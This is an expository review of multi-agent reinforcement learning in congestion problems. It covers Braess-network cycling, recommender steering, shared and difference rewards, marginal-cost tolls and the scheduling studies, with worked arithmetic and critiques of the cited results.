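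Other learning rules can settle on similar problems. In *D3C* (2020), a paper on agents that learn to compromise, ordinary gradient-descent learners on a Braess network settled at the equilibrium, with a total cost 80/65, or about 1.23, times the optimum. In *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan studied a smooth version of Q-learning, in which small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in behaviour. They proved that exploration brings such learners close to an equilibrium in any network game, where each agent interacts with its neighbours on a graph. The cycles therefore seem to depend on the abrupt choice rule as well as on the stale estimates.

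Cycling can also make a group slower. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) ran 100 Q-learners on the Braess network without its cross link, where an even split between the two routes is both the equilibrium and the optimum. All agents started with identical estimates and broke ties by choosing the upper route, so they all took it, found it slow, switched together to the lower route in the next round, and kept alternating. Only exploration disturbed the pattern. When everyone takes the same route, travel time is 2, a third longer than with an even split.

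### The game between designers

An operator that controls every agent can set all the learning rates to 0.6, but independent designers, each responsible for one agent, may prefer something else. Carissimo and colleagues model this as a two-stage game. Each designer first fixes a setting for one agent, and the agents then play the routing game for 100,000 rounds. A designer's payoff depends on the agent's average travel time. To look for stable settings, Carissimo and colleagues gave every agent the same value, changed it for one agent, and measured how far that agent's travel time fell below the group's average.

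| Setting | Others' choice | Best reply for one designer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.6, about the best for the group | About 0.01 |
| Learning rate | Below 0.05 | A high rate, such as 0.5 |
| Exploration rate | 0.01, the best for the group | A higher rate |
| Exploration rate | High | A low rate |

No common value was stable for either setting, because one designer could always gain by choosing a different one. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the learning-rate results to the noise and shifts that each agent faces. Fast learners make travel times noisy, which favours a slow learner, whereas slow learners leave travel times steady for long periods, and a fast learner can exploit each shift before the others react.

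The cost table suggests a simpler explanation. An agent that always crossed would never do worse than any learner facing the same traffic. A slow learner among fast ones can keep crossing while the others switch back and forth. A fast learner among slow ones needs only one trip to rediscover cross, while the others may need dozens. Both best replies are therefore ways to cross more often than everyone else. If all designers built agents that always crossed, the agents would be back at the equilibrium.

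Carissimo and colleagues expect that designers who choose freely will end up with a mixture of high and low learning rates, with little or no gain over the equilibrium. The evidence for this is indirect, since they tested single deviations and did not compute a stable mixture or its travel time. In populations with random learning rates averaging 0.5, the best reply stayed the same, but fewer rates gave a clear advantage.

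The measure compares the deviating agent with the group in the same run, so an agent could beat the average and still be slower than before it deviated, if its deviation weakened the cycles. This effect is probably small when only one agent in 100 deviates. The advantage of slow learning may also be specific to this set-up. In the 2026 study by Michailidis and colleagues, which had two large groups and fading exploration, the faster learners had shorter trips.

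### Is it collusion?

According to Carissimo and colleagues, researchers who study pricing algorithms use "algorithmic collusion" to mean that learning agents earn more than they would at the single-round equilibrium. The Braess cycles meet that definition. They also resemble *Edgeworth cycles*, in which sellers undercut one another step by step until one suddenly raises its price.

Collusion usually means an agreement among sellers at their customers' expense. Shorter trips on the Braess network do not come at anyone's expense in this way. The agents also cannot agree on anything or punish those who deviate, since each has only three numbers and no record of what others did. Carissimo and colleagues also use the word "coordination", which is fairer but still suggests more purpose than these agents have.

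Carissimo and colleagues take the charge of collusion more seriously when it is made against the designers. The best cycles require a common setting that each designer would want to abandon, so they argue that cycles with high average prices in a real market would be evidence that designers had colluded on their settings. That inference is weak, because designers who use the same software with its default settings would also end up with identical agents, without any agreement. The researchers also did not test a pricing game, and they leave open whether Q-learners with constant exploration would cycle in one.

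### Steering learners with signals

If mistaken estimates can keep agents near the optimum for a while, an outsider might keep them there by managing those mistakes. In the steering study, Carissimo and colleagues added a recommender that shows each agent one of m signals before every choice. The signals, which could be colours, have no fixed meaning. An agent keeps a separate set of three estimates for each signal and takes the route with the best estimate for the signal it sees. It can learn any response to the signals, and its reward remains its own travel time.

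The recommender knows every agent's estimates and the best allocation. In each round it works in roughly this order:

1. It finds the routes each agent would take under each available signal.
2. It chooses signals that bring the numbers on up and down as close as possible to an even split.
3. Where several signals lead an agent to the same useful route, it favours the one whose estimate the trip will improve most.
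4. It shows agents that would cross under every signal the one whose estimate for cross the trip will worsen most.

More signals give the recommender more to choose from. If each route is equally likely to be an agent's favourite under any given signal, the probability that none of m signals leads the agent to the route "up" is (2/3)ᵐ, which is about 30% with three signals and practically zero with 93. A signal that never changes has no effect, because the agent then learns from one set of estimates, as it would without signals.

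Carissimo and colleagues tested groups of 100 to 900 Q-learners with 3 to 93 signals. The learning rate was 0.1, and exploration fell to zero over 10,000 rounds. The researchers ran each combination 40 times and compared the recommender with random signals and with no signals at all.

| Signals | Where the group ended |
|---|---|
| Random, 3 signals | At the equilibrium |
| None | Better than the equilibrium, short of the optimum |
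| Chosen by the recommender, 3 signals | About as good as with none, reached slightly faster |
| Chosen by the recommender, 93 signals | Very close to the optimum |

The recommender beat both alternatives at every group size, but its advantage depends on knowing every driver's exact estimates, which no real navigation service does. Carissimo and colleagues call this assumption very restrictive. They tested only the Braess network, and on its larger version the method works by making agents believe that the cross route is slower than it is.

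Carissimo and colleagues also ran a version with three signals, each naming one of the three routes. The recommender with the shortest travel times often gave agents advice that it could predict they would disobey, based on what they had learned. The researchers call such advice manipulative. A variant that preferred advice the agents would follow kept their trust, but usually made trips longer.

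Steering should fail with learners whose regret vanishes. Carissimo and colleagues hypothesize this but did not test it, though on the Braess network it follows from the costs. An agent on up could have saved (u − 1)/n by crossing, whatever signal it saw, and the same holds on down with d in place of u. These savings are never negative, so an agent's regret can vanish only if they average to zero. In the long run, up and down must be almost empty in almost every round, which puts the group at the equilibrium. The recommender works on Q-learners because they can keep a false estimate of the cost of a route they no longer take. Payments can steer no-regret learners, as Carissimo and colleagues note, because a payment changes which route is best for the agent.

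## One reward for the whole team

The simplest way to change which choice is best for each agent is to give all agents the same reward. In route choice, each driver's reward would be the negative of all drivers' total travel time, instead of the negative of their own.

A shared reward removes the conflict of interest between agents. If one agent switches routes and adds a minute to the total travel time, its reward falls by as much as everyone else's. The group's performance is then the potential, so the convergence results for potential games apply to learners that lower the total travel time. On Pigou's roads, the even split becomes the only equilibrium.

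Bad equilibria can survive even when the agents share one reward. In the game with three agents and six resources, the total is 6 if every agent takes the short option and 15 if every agent takes the long one. If all three are on the long option and one switches back alone, it crowds resources that the other two still use, and the total rises from 15 to 16. So no agent switches alone, and at least two would have to switch together to improve the total.

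### Noise from everybody else

A shared reward also makes learning harder. It depends on what everybody did, so credit assignment becomes more difficult as the group grows. Suppose N drivers use Pigou's roads, and the narrow road takes x/N minutes when x drivers are on it. Each driver currently takes the narrow road with probability 0.3, which is too rarely to minimize total travel time. If one more driver takes it, that driver saves 0.7 minutes and delays the others by a combined 0.3 minutes, so the total falls by 0.4 minutes. A driver who learns from the total has to detect this change while every other driver also chooses at random, and each of their choices moves the total by about as much.

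| | 10 drivers | 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one driver's choice on the total | about 0.4 minutes | about 0.4 minutes |
| Typical variation caused by the other drivers | 0.55 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of the variance due to the driver's own choice | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| Trips needed to tell the roads apart | about 30 | about 3,400 |

The last row assumes that the driver tries both roads equally often and can tell them apart once the difference between their average rewards is twice its standard error. With an individual reward, one trip on each road would be enough, since the narrow road takes about 0.3 minutes and the wide one takes 1. The driver would quickly learn to crowd the narrow road. The shared reward favours the right allocation, but the other drivers will also have changed their habits over the 3,400 trips needed to tell the roads apart.

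The same arithmetic applies to policy gradient methods in general. After each trial, the learner takes the group's result, subtracts the result it expected, and multiplies the difference by the direction in which its parameters would make its last action more likely. The other agents' choices do not depend on this agent's choice, so their effect averages out over many trials. In any single trial, however, it is fully present. Variances of independent effects add up, which gives, for agent i's gradient estimate ĝᵢ,

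Var(ĝᵢ) ≈ σ²_self + (N − 1) · σ²_others

Here σ²_self is the noise from the agent's own exploration, and σ²_others is the noise that each other agent adds. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) worked out how this excess variance arises, and Yang and Liu (2026) start from the formula in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. If both terms equal one unit, the variance is 10 units for 10 agents and 1,000 for 1,000 agents, so the larger group needs 100 times as many trials for an equally precise estimate.

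Giving each agent the group's average reward instead of the total does not help, because dividing by N shrinks the effect of the agent's own action along with the noise. A gradient estimate with low variance can still be unreliable. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, analyses a toy game in which N agents each choose between two actions. As N grows, the variance of the gradient estimate falls, but the chance that a single-sample step points in the right direction falls exponentially.

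The noise may be tolerable for small teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents on one collective reward, independent PPO with a shared network, trained on only the team reward, has matched dedicated credit-assignment methods on StarCraft benchmarks. Those teams have at most a few dozen units, far fewer than a thousand drivers.

### A one-step game with exact answers

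Yang and Liu measured the noise in a game simple enough that the gradient can be computed exactly. N agents each place one unit of demand on one of N resources. Resource n has a capacity cₙ, drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. If xₙ agents choose it, it adds xₙ²/cₙ to the total cost, and every agent's reward is the negative of that total. They gave the agents random fixed policies, sampled 4,000 joint choices, and compared each agent's gradient estimate with the true gradient.

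The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a factor of about 640 for 300 times as many agents. If the formula's two terms stay fixed, it predicts an increase by a factor of at most about 375, so the noise grew faster than predicted. Yang and Liu had already subtracted the exact expected reward from each result, so even a critic that estimates the expected reward perfectly would not remove this noise, which comes from what the other agents happened to do. This is a reason to doubt that MAPPO's central critic alone can solve this problem for a large team with a shared reward.

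### Steering by a reference load

Yang and Liu's method, DG-PG, gives each agent a second learning signal that contains much less noise. It requires a *reference state*, which is a description of what an efficient system would look like. In the one-step game, this is the allocation that loads every resource in proportion to its capacity. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the reference load for every resource from the model.
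2. Let the agents act, and measure the actual loads.
3. Tell each agent how far the load on its chosen resource exceeds the reference. A positive number makes the choice less likely in future, and a negative one makes it more likely.
4. Mix this guidance with the usual signal from the shared reward, giving the guidance a weight α between 0 and 1.

If the average capacity is 1, a resource with capacity 1.5 should carry 1.5 units. When three agents choose it, each receives a guidance signal of 1.5 against that choice. When only one agent chooses it, the signal is 0.5 in favour. The signal depends only on the agents that chose the same resource, and that group stays small as the number of agents grows because the number of resources grows too. The signal's measured variance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

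Each agent therefore gets its own guidance, even though all agents share one reward. Apart from a factor for capacity, an agent's guidance in this game equals the marginal cost of its choice minus the marginal cost at the balanced load. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's school used for schedulers on computing grids, are meant to capture a similar quantity.

Yang and Liu base their reference for servers in a data centre on queueing theory. Delay climbs steeply as a server approaches its capacity, so keeping servers equally full keeps the total delay low. The reference therefore gives every server the same load relative to its capacity, separately for processors and memory. An agent's guidance is the excess load on the server it picked, weighted by how much processor time and memory its job needs.

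Three theorems support the method.

| Theorem | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary points | Guidance neither adds nor removes points at which learning stops | The reference does not depend on the agents' policies; moving towards it always improves the group's expected reward; the policies are flexible enough |
| Variance | At the best α, the variance of an agent's gradient estimate does not grow with N | As above, and each load changes by a bounded amount per step, however many agents there are |
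| Number of updates | The group gets within ε of the optimal reward in on the order of 1/ε³ updates, whatever N is | As above, and the reward changes smoothly with the policies, with a small gradient only near the optimum |

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about moving towards the reference. If every step towards the reference improves the expected reward, whatever the starting point, then the reference must be the best state. Yang and Liu write that DG-PG does not need an exact optimum, but their condition, as stated, requires the reference to be one. For the data centre, they prove that moving towards the reference reduces the imbalance between servers. They do not prove the further condition that less imbalance means a higher reward. That condition can hold only roughly, because their reward also penalises energy use, which is lowest when the most efficient servers do the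 most work.

The variance theorem also has a limitation. The best α approaches 1 as the group grows, so the noise disappears because the agents almost ignore the shared reward. In their large tests, Yang and Liu fixed α at 0.9, which leaves 1% of the shared reward's variance. In the one-step game with 1,500 agents, that is about 57, compared with about 2 from the guidance. The remaining variance is much smaller than the original but still grows with N. The theorem on the number of updates assumes both a fixed α and a variance that does not grow, and the variance theorem does not provide both at once.

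Yang and Liu list both the system optimum and the Wardrop equilibrium, the traffic engineer's name for user equilibrium, as possible references for traffic, but only the system optimum fits a shared reward. On Pigou's roads, using the equilibrium as the reference would steer all 1,000 drivers onto the narrow road and raise the total from 750 minutes to 1,000.

### Up to 1,500 dispatchers

Yang and Liu's main test is a simulated data centre in which N agents dispatch jobs to N servers. The servers come in twelve types, modelled on Amazon's, that differ in speed and efficiency. Some jobs mainly need processors and others mainly memory, a few are very large, and the arrival rate rises and falls. These conditions break the assumptions of the queueing model behind the reference. The reward penalises the average queue per server and a measure of energy use.

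The comparison includes MAPPO and IPPO. Here both train one network for all agents and learn from the same shared reward, so they differ only in the critic. Many studies do not keep network sharing and reward the same across the methods they compare.

With two agents, all the methods performed about equally well. The table gives the average rewards for five and ten agents, where values closer to zero are better.

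| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

The central critic gave a small advantage with five agents but none with ten, where the two results were well within each other's spread. DG-PG did far better than either, even though Yang and Liu trained it for only 200 episodes and the other two for 500.

This comparison used very simple linear models because MAPPO and IPPO had failed with neural networks. In about 20 tuning runs, either the critic learned too slowly to be useful or the agents settled too early on a poor choice. These runs had only two or five agents, so the failures cannot be due mainly to a large number of other learners. Yang and Liu also attribute them to the mixed servers and irregular workload. Because of these failures, they left MAPPO and IPPO out of the larger tests, so DG-PG is not compared with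 any other learning method beyond ten agents.

At larger sizes, its main competitor is Best-Fit, a central rule that sends each job to the fullest server with room for it.

| Servers and agents | DG-PG | Best-Fit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −50.82 |
| 50 | −11.13 | −10.88 | −37.98 |
| 100 | −10.84 | −10.77 | −33.04 |
| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −32.40 |
| 500 | −10.52 | −10.66 | −30.32 |
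| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −29.01 |

Best-Fit was about 9% better than DG-PG with 10 servers, but DG-PG was about 2% better with 1,500. DG-PG came within 10% of its final reward after about five episodes on average, which took 35 minutes on a laptop at the largest size. However, with 100 or more agents, each episode supplies up to 440,000 decisions, all of which train the agents' one shared network.

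The task is also easier than one might expect with 1,500 separate learners. From 50 servers upwards, each agent picks only a group of similar servers, and a fixed rule places the job within the group. There are 75 groups at the largest size. Every agent also observes the state of the whole data centre, in summary form at the larger sizes, so the agents act without a central dispatcher but still rely on central information.

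Even ten agents learned poorly from a shared reward alone, but guidance from a good model of the efficient state made up for this. It is unclear how much the shared reward still contributes once agents have this guidance, because Yang and Liu tested no agents that learned from the guidance alone. They also tested no agents with individual rewards, such as the waiting time of each agent's own job. With 50 agents, a guidance weight of 0.2 led to slower learning at first than a weight of 0.8, but to a slightly better final result, at −8.75 against −9.04. The shared reward may therefore correct small errors in the model late in training, though the difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

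### Own and shared rewards in other scheduling studies

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) makes a direct comparison in edge computing, where devices such as phones can send work to a nearby server. It simulates up to 50 battery-powered devices that at each step wait, process data themselves or offload the work. Offloading carries a penalty that grows with the number of devices offloading at once. If the penalty grows linearly, a device that joins n others incurs a penalty of n and adds 1 to the penalty of each of the others, so its own penalty is only half of the total it adds.

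Independent Q-learners with individual rewards overused the server. In the larger systems, the group would have done better if no device had offloaded. Giving the Q-learners a common reward aligned their incentives but made the learning signal noisier, and Fox and colleagues report that the benefit was limited. MAPPO was competitive in small systems but fell behind as devices were added. With 10 devices and about six times as much training, however, it came close to the best method.

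The best method keeps a separate learning problem for each agent and limits how often each can offload. The agents learn within these limits while a slower process adjusts the limits to lower the total cost. Each agent computes the penalty from the others' limits instead of their actual choices, which removes their randomness from its signal. Like DG-PG, the method makes each agent's learning reflect the group's interest without making the agent learn from the group's total. Fox and colleagues call their environments toy models and their results a proof of concept.

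In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), which assigns tasks to drones, drones with individual rewards completed more missions in fewer steps than drones with a shared reward. The paper attributes the gap to credit assignment, which becomes harder as drones are added. The gap narrowed when tasks were plentiful and rewards easy to earn. A drone that completes a task usually helps the team, so individual rewards do little harm here, whereas the devices in Fox's simulation harm one another when each maximizes its own reward.

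Many studies combine individual and team rewards, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Rafid, Famitafreshi and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Offloading*, attribute cooperation among their mobile devices to a "shared global reward", but each device's reward is the inverse of its own cost plus a weighted inverse of the average cost. Their method reached an average cost of about 0.35, compared with about 1.25 for a neural-network version of Q-learning. But the two methods also differ in how they learn and which actions they allow, and the study includes no run without the average-cost term.

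In factories, a shared reward often also arrives late. The usual aim is a short *makespan*, the time at which the last job is finished, which is known only when the schedule is complete. An agent must then work out which of its earlier decisions mattered, as well as separate its contribution from everyone else's. *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Factory-wide Dynamic Scheduling* (2024) addresses the delay by adding an agent that sets long-term goals for the agents in charge of individual operations.

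Link, Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *An Analysis of the Coordination Gap between Joint and Modular Learning*, kept the makespan reward fixed and changed only the training. One agent chooses which operation to schedule next, and another chooses the vehicle that carries the job between machines. The researchers either trained the two together or trained each alongside a fixed rule and paired them afterwards. Joint training gave schedules about 3% shorter than the best separately trained pair. The advantage averaged 3% to 4% when neither machines nor vehicles were the clear bottleneck, and about 1% when one of them was.

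With only two agents, the noise from the other learner is small, so this result is weak evidence about large teams. Link and colleagues also tested 40 combinations of fixed rules, and the best one produced shorter schedules than every trained agent, joint or separate.

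## Paying each agent for its own effect on the total

Most of the noise in a shared reward comes from things the agent could not have changed. A *difference reward* subtracts them. Write G for the performance of the whole system, which in a congestion problem is the total cost with a minus sign. Agent i's difference reward is then

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

with everyone else's choices held fixed in both terms. The last term does not contain agent i, so nothing that agent i does can alter it. If a new action raises Dᵢ by some amount, it raises G by the same amount, and the reverse holds too. G is therefore a potential for agents with difference rewards, just as it is for agents with a shared reward, and the two schemes have the same equilibria. That includes the bad ones, such as the equilibrium with a total of 15 in the game with three agents and six resources.

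David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, call it the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees his town as it would be if he had never lived.

On Pigou's roads, taking one driver off the wide road saves that driver's 1 minute and nothing else, so D = −1. Taking one of x drivers off the narrow road saves the driver's own x/1000 minutes and also a thousandth of a minute for each of the other x − 1. A driver deciding whether to join the narrow road therefore faces these costs:

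| Drivers already on the narrow road | Own travel time after joining | Delay added to the others | Sum | Better choice under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.601 | Narrow |
| 499 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.999 | Narrow |
| 500 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 1.001 | Wide |
| 900 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 1.801 | Wide |

Drivers stop joining the narrow road at 500, the system optimum. The incentive there is only a thousandth of a minute, and learners that explore will constantly overshoot 500. This hardly matters, because the total barely changes near the optimum. With 520 drivers on the narrow road instead of 500, it is 750.4 minutes instead of 750.

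The difference reward is much less noisy than the shared reward. With 1,000 drivers who each take the narrow road with probability 0.3, the others' choices make the shared reward vary by about 5.8 minutes, but make the difference reward vary by only about 0.03 minutes on the narrow road and not at all on the wide one. One trip on each road is therefore enough to tell the roads apart. The noise on the narrow road is larger in small groups (0.27 minutes with 10 drivers) because the fraction of drivers who take that road varies more.

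The difference reward removes more noise when each agent can affect less of the system. On Pigou's roads, the subtraction removes everything that happens on the road the driver did not take. If each agent's action affected every part of the system, the subtraction would remove nothing, and the difference reward would be as noisy as the shared one.

### The same incentive as a toll

For a resource with cost f and load x, removing one user lowers the total cost by

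x · f(x) − (x − 1) · f(x − 1) = f(x) + (x − 1) · [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

The first term on the right is the user's own cost and the second is the user's marginal cost. An agent with an own reward already feels the first term. Charging it the second gives it the difference reward, and Pigou proposed such a charge in 1920. The usual formula for a *marginal-cost toll* replaces the step from x − 1 to x by a derivative:

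toll = x · f′(x)

On the narrow road, the travel time and the toll are each x/1000 minutes. Their sum, 2x/1000, equals the 1 minute on the wide road when x = 500. Martin Beckmann and colleagues proved in 1956 that with such tolls on every road, the user equilibrium has the lowest possible total travel time.

The toll and the difference reward agree when each user is a small part of the load, but they can differ when there are few users. *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Pigou's example with 10 drivers, where the wide road takes 10 minutes and the narrow road takes one minute per driver on it. If four drivers are on the narrow road, a fifth would have a travel time of 5 and a toll of 5, which equals the wide road's 10, so the fifth driver has no reason to switch. Under the toll, four and five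 drivers on the narrow road are therefore both equilibria, with total travel times of 76 and 75 minutes. The difference reward counts the fifth driver's 5 minutes of travel plus 4 minutes of delay to the others, a total of 9, so the driver switches. The toll is slightly too high because the derivative formula counts the driver among the people being delayed.

The schemes differ more in what somebody has to know in order to compute them:

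| Reward | Information needed after each trip |
|---|---|
| Own | The agent's own travel time |
| Shared | The total over all agents |
| Difference | The load and the cost curve of each resource the agent used, or a model of the whole system if the resources affect one another |
| Own plus toll | The agent's own travel time, the travel time on an empty road, and one constant |

The last row follows from the formula traffic engineers usually use for travel time on a road, f(x) = F + p · x^β, where F is the time on an empty road and β determines how sharply congestion sets in. Then x · f′(x) = β · p · x^β = β · (f − F), so the toll is β times the driver's own delay. With β = 4, a common choice, a trip that takes 12 minutes instead of 10 carries a toll of 8 minutes. A driver can calculate the toll without knowing how many others were on the road, since the delay already reflects their number.

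Ramos and colleagues object that only a central authority with a full view of the traffic, or agents who can compute the total themselves, can work out difference rewards. This is too strong when the total cost is the sum of the costs on each road, because the loads on a driver's own route are then enough to work out that driver's reward. But drivers do not usually know those loads either.

### Packets, jobs and commuters

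Tumer and Wolpert first tried the idea on data routing. They simulated small networks of 5 to 18 nodes and compared them before and after adding links. In the baseline, every router sent its packets down the path with the lowest cost for those packets. The simulation gave it the exact current cost of every path, which no real shortest-path router knows. The routers tested against this baseline learned from a difference reward. They kept a record of past loads and rewards, looked up the most similar past situation for each possible choice, and took the choice with the best recorded reward.

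One of the networks is the standard Braess example with different numbers. The table gives the average cost per packet.

| Load | Shortest path, before the link | Shortest path, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

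At low loads both kinds of router profit from the link. At higher loads the shortest-path routers crowd onto it, whereas the learning routers use it sparingly. Over all 26 combinations of network and load, the new links raised costs in 18 cases under shortest-path routing, by up to 31%, and in 5 cases under the difference reward, by up to 7%. Tumer and Wolpert put the largest gap between the two methods at 32%. (One line of their results, 8.35 against 5.93, implies 41%.)

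They also stress that their routers beat the baseline with less information, which is only partly true. In the main runs, a "steering" parameter of 0.5 gave a share of the routing decisions to a second algorithm, which knew the load on every node and directly computed the best choice for the reward. Without that help, the learning routers did no better than shortest-path routing on the network in the table, and worse on the largest one. On the other two networks, they needed very little steering. The experiment is good evidence that the difference reward is the right objective, but weaker evidence that simple learners can learn to maximize it on their own.

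In 2003, Tumer and Lawson applied the method to job scheduling in *Collectives for Multiple Resource Job Scheduling Across Heterogeneous Servers*. They simulated 200 agents, four on each of 50 connected servers. Servers and jobs differed in two respects, such as processing speed and memory. Each server could run only the first job in its queue, so if it lacked the memory for that job, it stood idle until an agent sent the job to a neighbouring server. Each agent learned the probabilities with which to keep a job or send it to each neighbour. The performance measure was the share of incoming jobs that the system completed.

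| Jobs arriving | Servers | Own reward | Shared reward | Difference-type reward | Load balancing | Random shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Similar | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.997 | 0.932 |
| Few | Very mixed | 0.635 | 0.670 | 0.793 | 0.225 | 0.644 |
| Many | Very mixed | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.249 | 0.097 | 0.194 |

The difference-type reward beat the shared reward and the own reward in every setting, including a fourth one with many jobs and similar servers. In both settings with very mixed servers, agents with own or shared rewards ended within a few points of random shipping. The shared-reward result fits the earlier arithmetic on noise.

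Tumer and Lawson claim in their abstract an advantage of up to four times over load balancing, but their results support about 3.5 and 2.6 times in the two settings with mixed servers. Random shipping also beat load balancing in those settings. Load balancing was a poor rule for this system because it evened out the load across queues but did nothing about a blocked job at the front. Where servers were similar and jobs few, it came within 0.3% of perfect and performed best.

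The reward also only approximates a difference reward. It credits an agent with the completed jobs that it handled, as a share of all jobs that arrived. But a shipped job goes to the front of the neighbour's queue and delays jobs that the agent never handled, and a true difference reward would penalize the agent for those delays.

*Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino) models 1,000 drivers who each choose one of nine departure slots. A slot can carry 250 drivers, and those who do not get through stay on the road into the next slot. The middle slot is the most valuable. In the harder version of the model, crowding also cuts the number who get through. With 300 drivers on the road, only 205 get through, and with 500, only about 90 do.

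The study tested two measures of success, one for a city manager who cares about throughput and one for drivers who care about arriving on time. Q-learners with difference rewards reached 93% to 96% of the optimum. Those with the shared reward reached 63% to 68%, hardly better than the 62% to 64% of random choice. Learners with own rewards ended between 48% and 72%. When the aim was throughput, they improved for about 70 rounds as they found the good slots, then got worse as everyone moved into them.

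When the aim was punctuality, all 1,000 drivers wanted to arrive in the middle slot. Drivers rewarded only for their own punctuality were late more often than drivers whose reward also counted the delays they caused. As in the Braess network, when every driver pursued a private goal, most did worse by that same goal. A later book chapter, *Traffic Congestion Management as a Learning Agent Coordination Problem* (Tumer, Agogino and Welch, 2009), added a second problem in which drivers choose lanes, and again found that difference-type rewards worked significantly better than purely individual or purely shared ones.

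### Route choice with own, difference and toll rewards

*Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice* (Grunitzki, Ramos and Bazzan, 2014) compares two rewards for Q-learning drivers who choose a route rather than a departure time. Drivers given a difference reward produced a lower overall travel time than drivers rewarded with their own travel time. Grunitzki's master's dissertation, *Aprendizado por reforço multiagente* (2014), tested both rewards on two road networks. Difference rewards were clearly better on one network, but the two rewards gave equivalent results on the other, where more drivers were learning at once.

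Ramos and colleagues replaced the difference reward with the toll. In their *toll-based Q-learning*, each driver picks a route, observes the travel time f, computes the toll β(f − F), and updates the estimate for that route with the reward −(f + toll). Ramos and colleagues consider computing the toll after the trip fairer than announcing it in advance, because an advance toll has to rely on old traffic. In their 10-driver example, 6, then 10, then 5 drivers take the narrow road on three successive days. If each day's toll is the marginal cost from the day before, those drivers pay 0, 6 and 10, so on the third day, when the split is optimal, they pay double what they should. Tolls computed after each trip are 6, 10 and 5.

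They tested the method on 15 networks with 1,700 to 360,600 drivers, each choosing among 4 to 16 routes, over 10,000 rounds and 30 repetitions. The scores below show how close the average travel time came to the system optimum. A score of 1 means it matched the optimum, and 0.9 means it was 10% higher.

| Networks | Own reward | Difference reward | Own reward plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Braess-type networks (average) | 0.880 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
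| Textbook network with 13 nodes | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Anaheim | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Sioux Falls | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| All 15 (average) | 0.907 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The toll and the difference reward performed almost equally, as the derivation predicts. The toll did slightly better overall, but the difference was not significant at the study's chosen 5% level.

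Ramos and colleagues report that tolls made trips 9.1% faster on average. Nearly all of that gain comes from the Braess-type networks, which are designed to make selfish routing fail. On the models of three real places, the toll improved the score by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, because drivers with own rewards were already within 4% of the optimum. This may also be why Grunitzki found no difference on one network, since a better reward can't help much where selfish routing is already close to optimal. Ramos and colleagues expect larger savings in practice, citing an estimate that the gap in real cities is around 30%, but the small gaps in their own three city models don't support this.

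Their paper also includes a proof that toll-based Q-learners converge to the optimum, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that each driver tries every route infinitely often, although the exploration rate shrinks by a constant factor each round, typically 0.999. A driver therefore makes only about 1,000 random trips however long training lasts, or about 60 per route with 16 routes. The experiments suggest that this much exploration is usually enough, though the proof does not cover this case.

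### When the counterfactual is missing or wrong

Agent i's difference reward depends on what the total would have been without agent i. When the total follows from a formula, anyone who knows the loads can evaluate the formula twice, with and without the agent. When the total comes from a traffic simulator, each agent's removal needs its own run, so 1,000 drivers need 1,000 extra runs per round. On a real road, the same round can't be repeated without the agent.

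An action's effect can also be delayed. Tumer and Wolpert give an example with a single router that splits its packets between two links. Link A's cost is the square of its share of the last 1,000 packets, and link B's cost is its share, unsquared. If the router always picks the link that is cheaper at the moment, about 62% of its packets take link A and the average cost is 0.382. Sending 55% down link A would lower the average cost to 0.369. Each packet raises the cost for the packets that follow it, and a reward that covers only the present moment leaves that out. Tumer and Wolpert deliberately used such a reward in their own routing tests, as a shortcut to give routers quick feedback.

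Estimates are the obvious substitute, but their quality varies. For commuters who want to arrive on time, Tumer, Welch and Agogino used a formula that needs only the driver's own chosen slot, arrival slot and target. It penalises the driver for every extra slot spent on the road, assuming that the people held up have the same target. In their test all drivers had the same target, so this assumption held. With mixed targets, the driver would have to know or guess when the others wanted to arrive.

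Some errors do little damage. On Pigou's roads, where the total is 1,000 minutes without a toll and 750 at best, a toll of half the right size puts 667 drivers on the narrow road, for a total of 778. A toll four times too large puts 200 there, for a total of 840. Errors that differ between roads can make the total worse than it would be without tolls. Take two identical roads that each take x/1000 minutes. Without tolls, the 1,000 drivers split evenly, and the total of 500 minutes is optimal. If the toll on only one road uses β = 4 where the true value is 1, only 286 drivers take that road and the total rises to 592.

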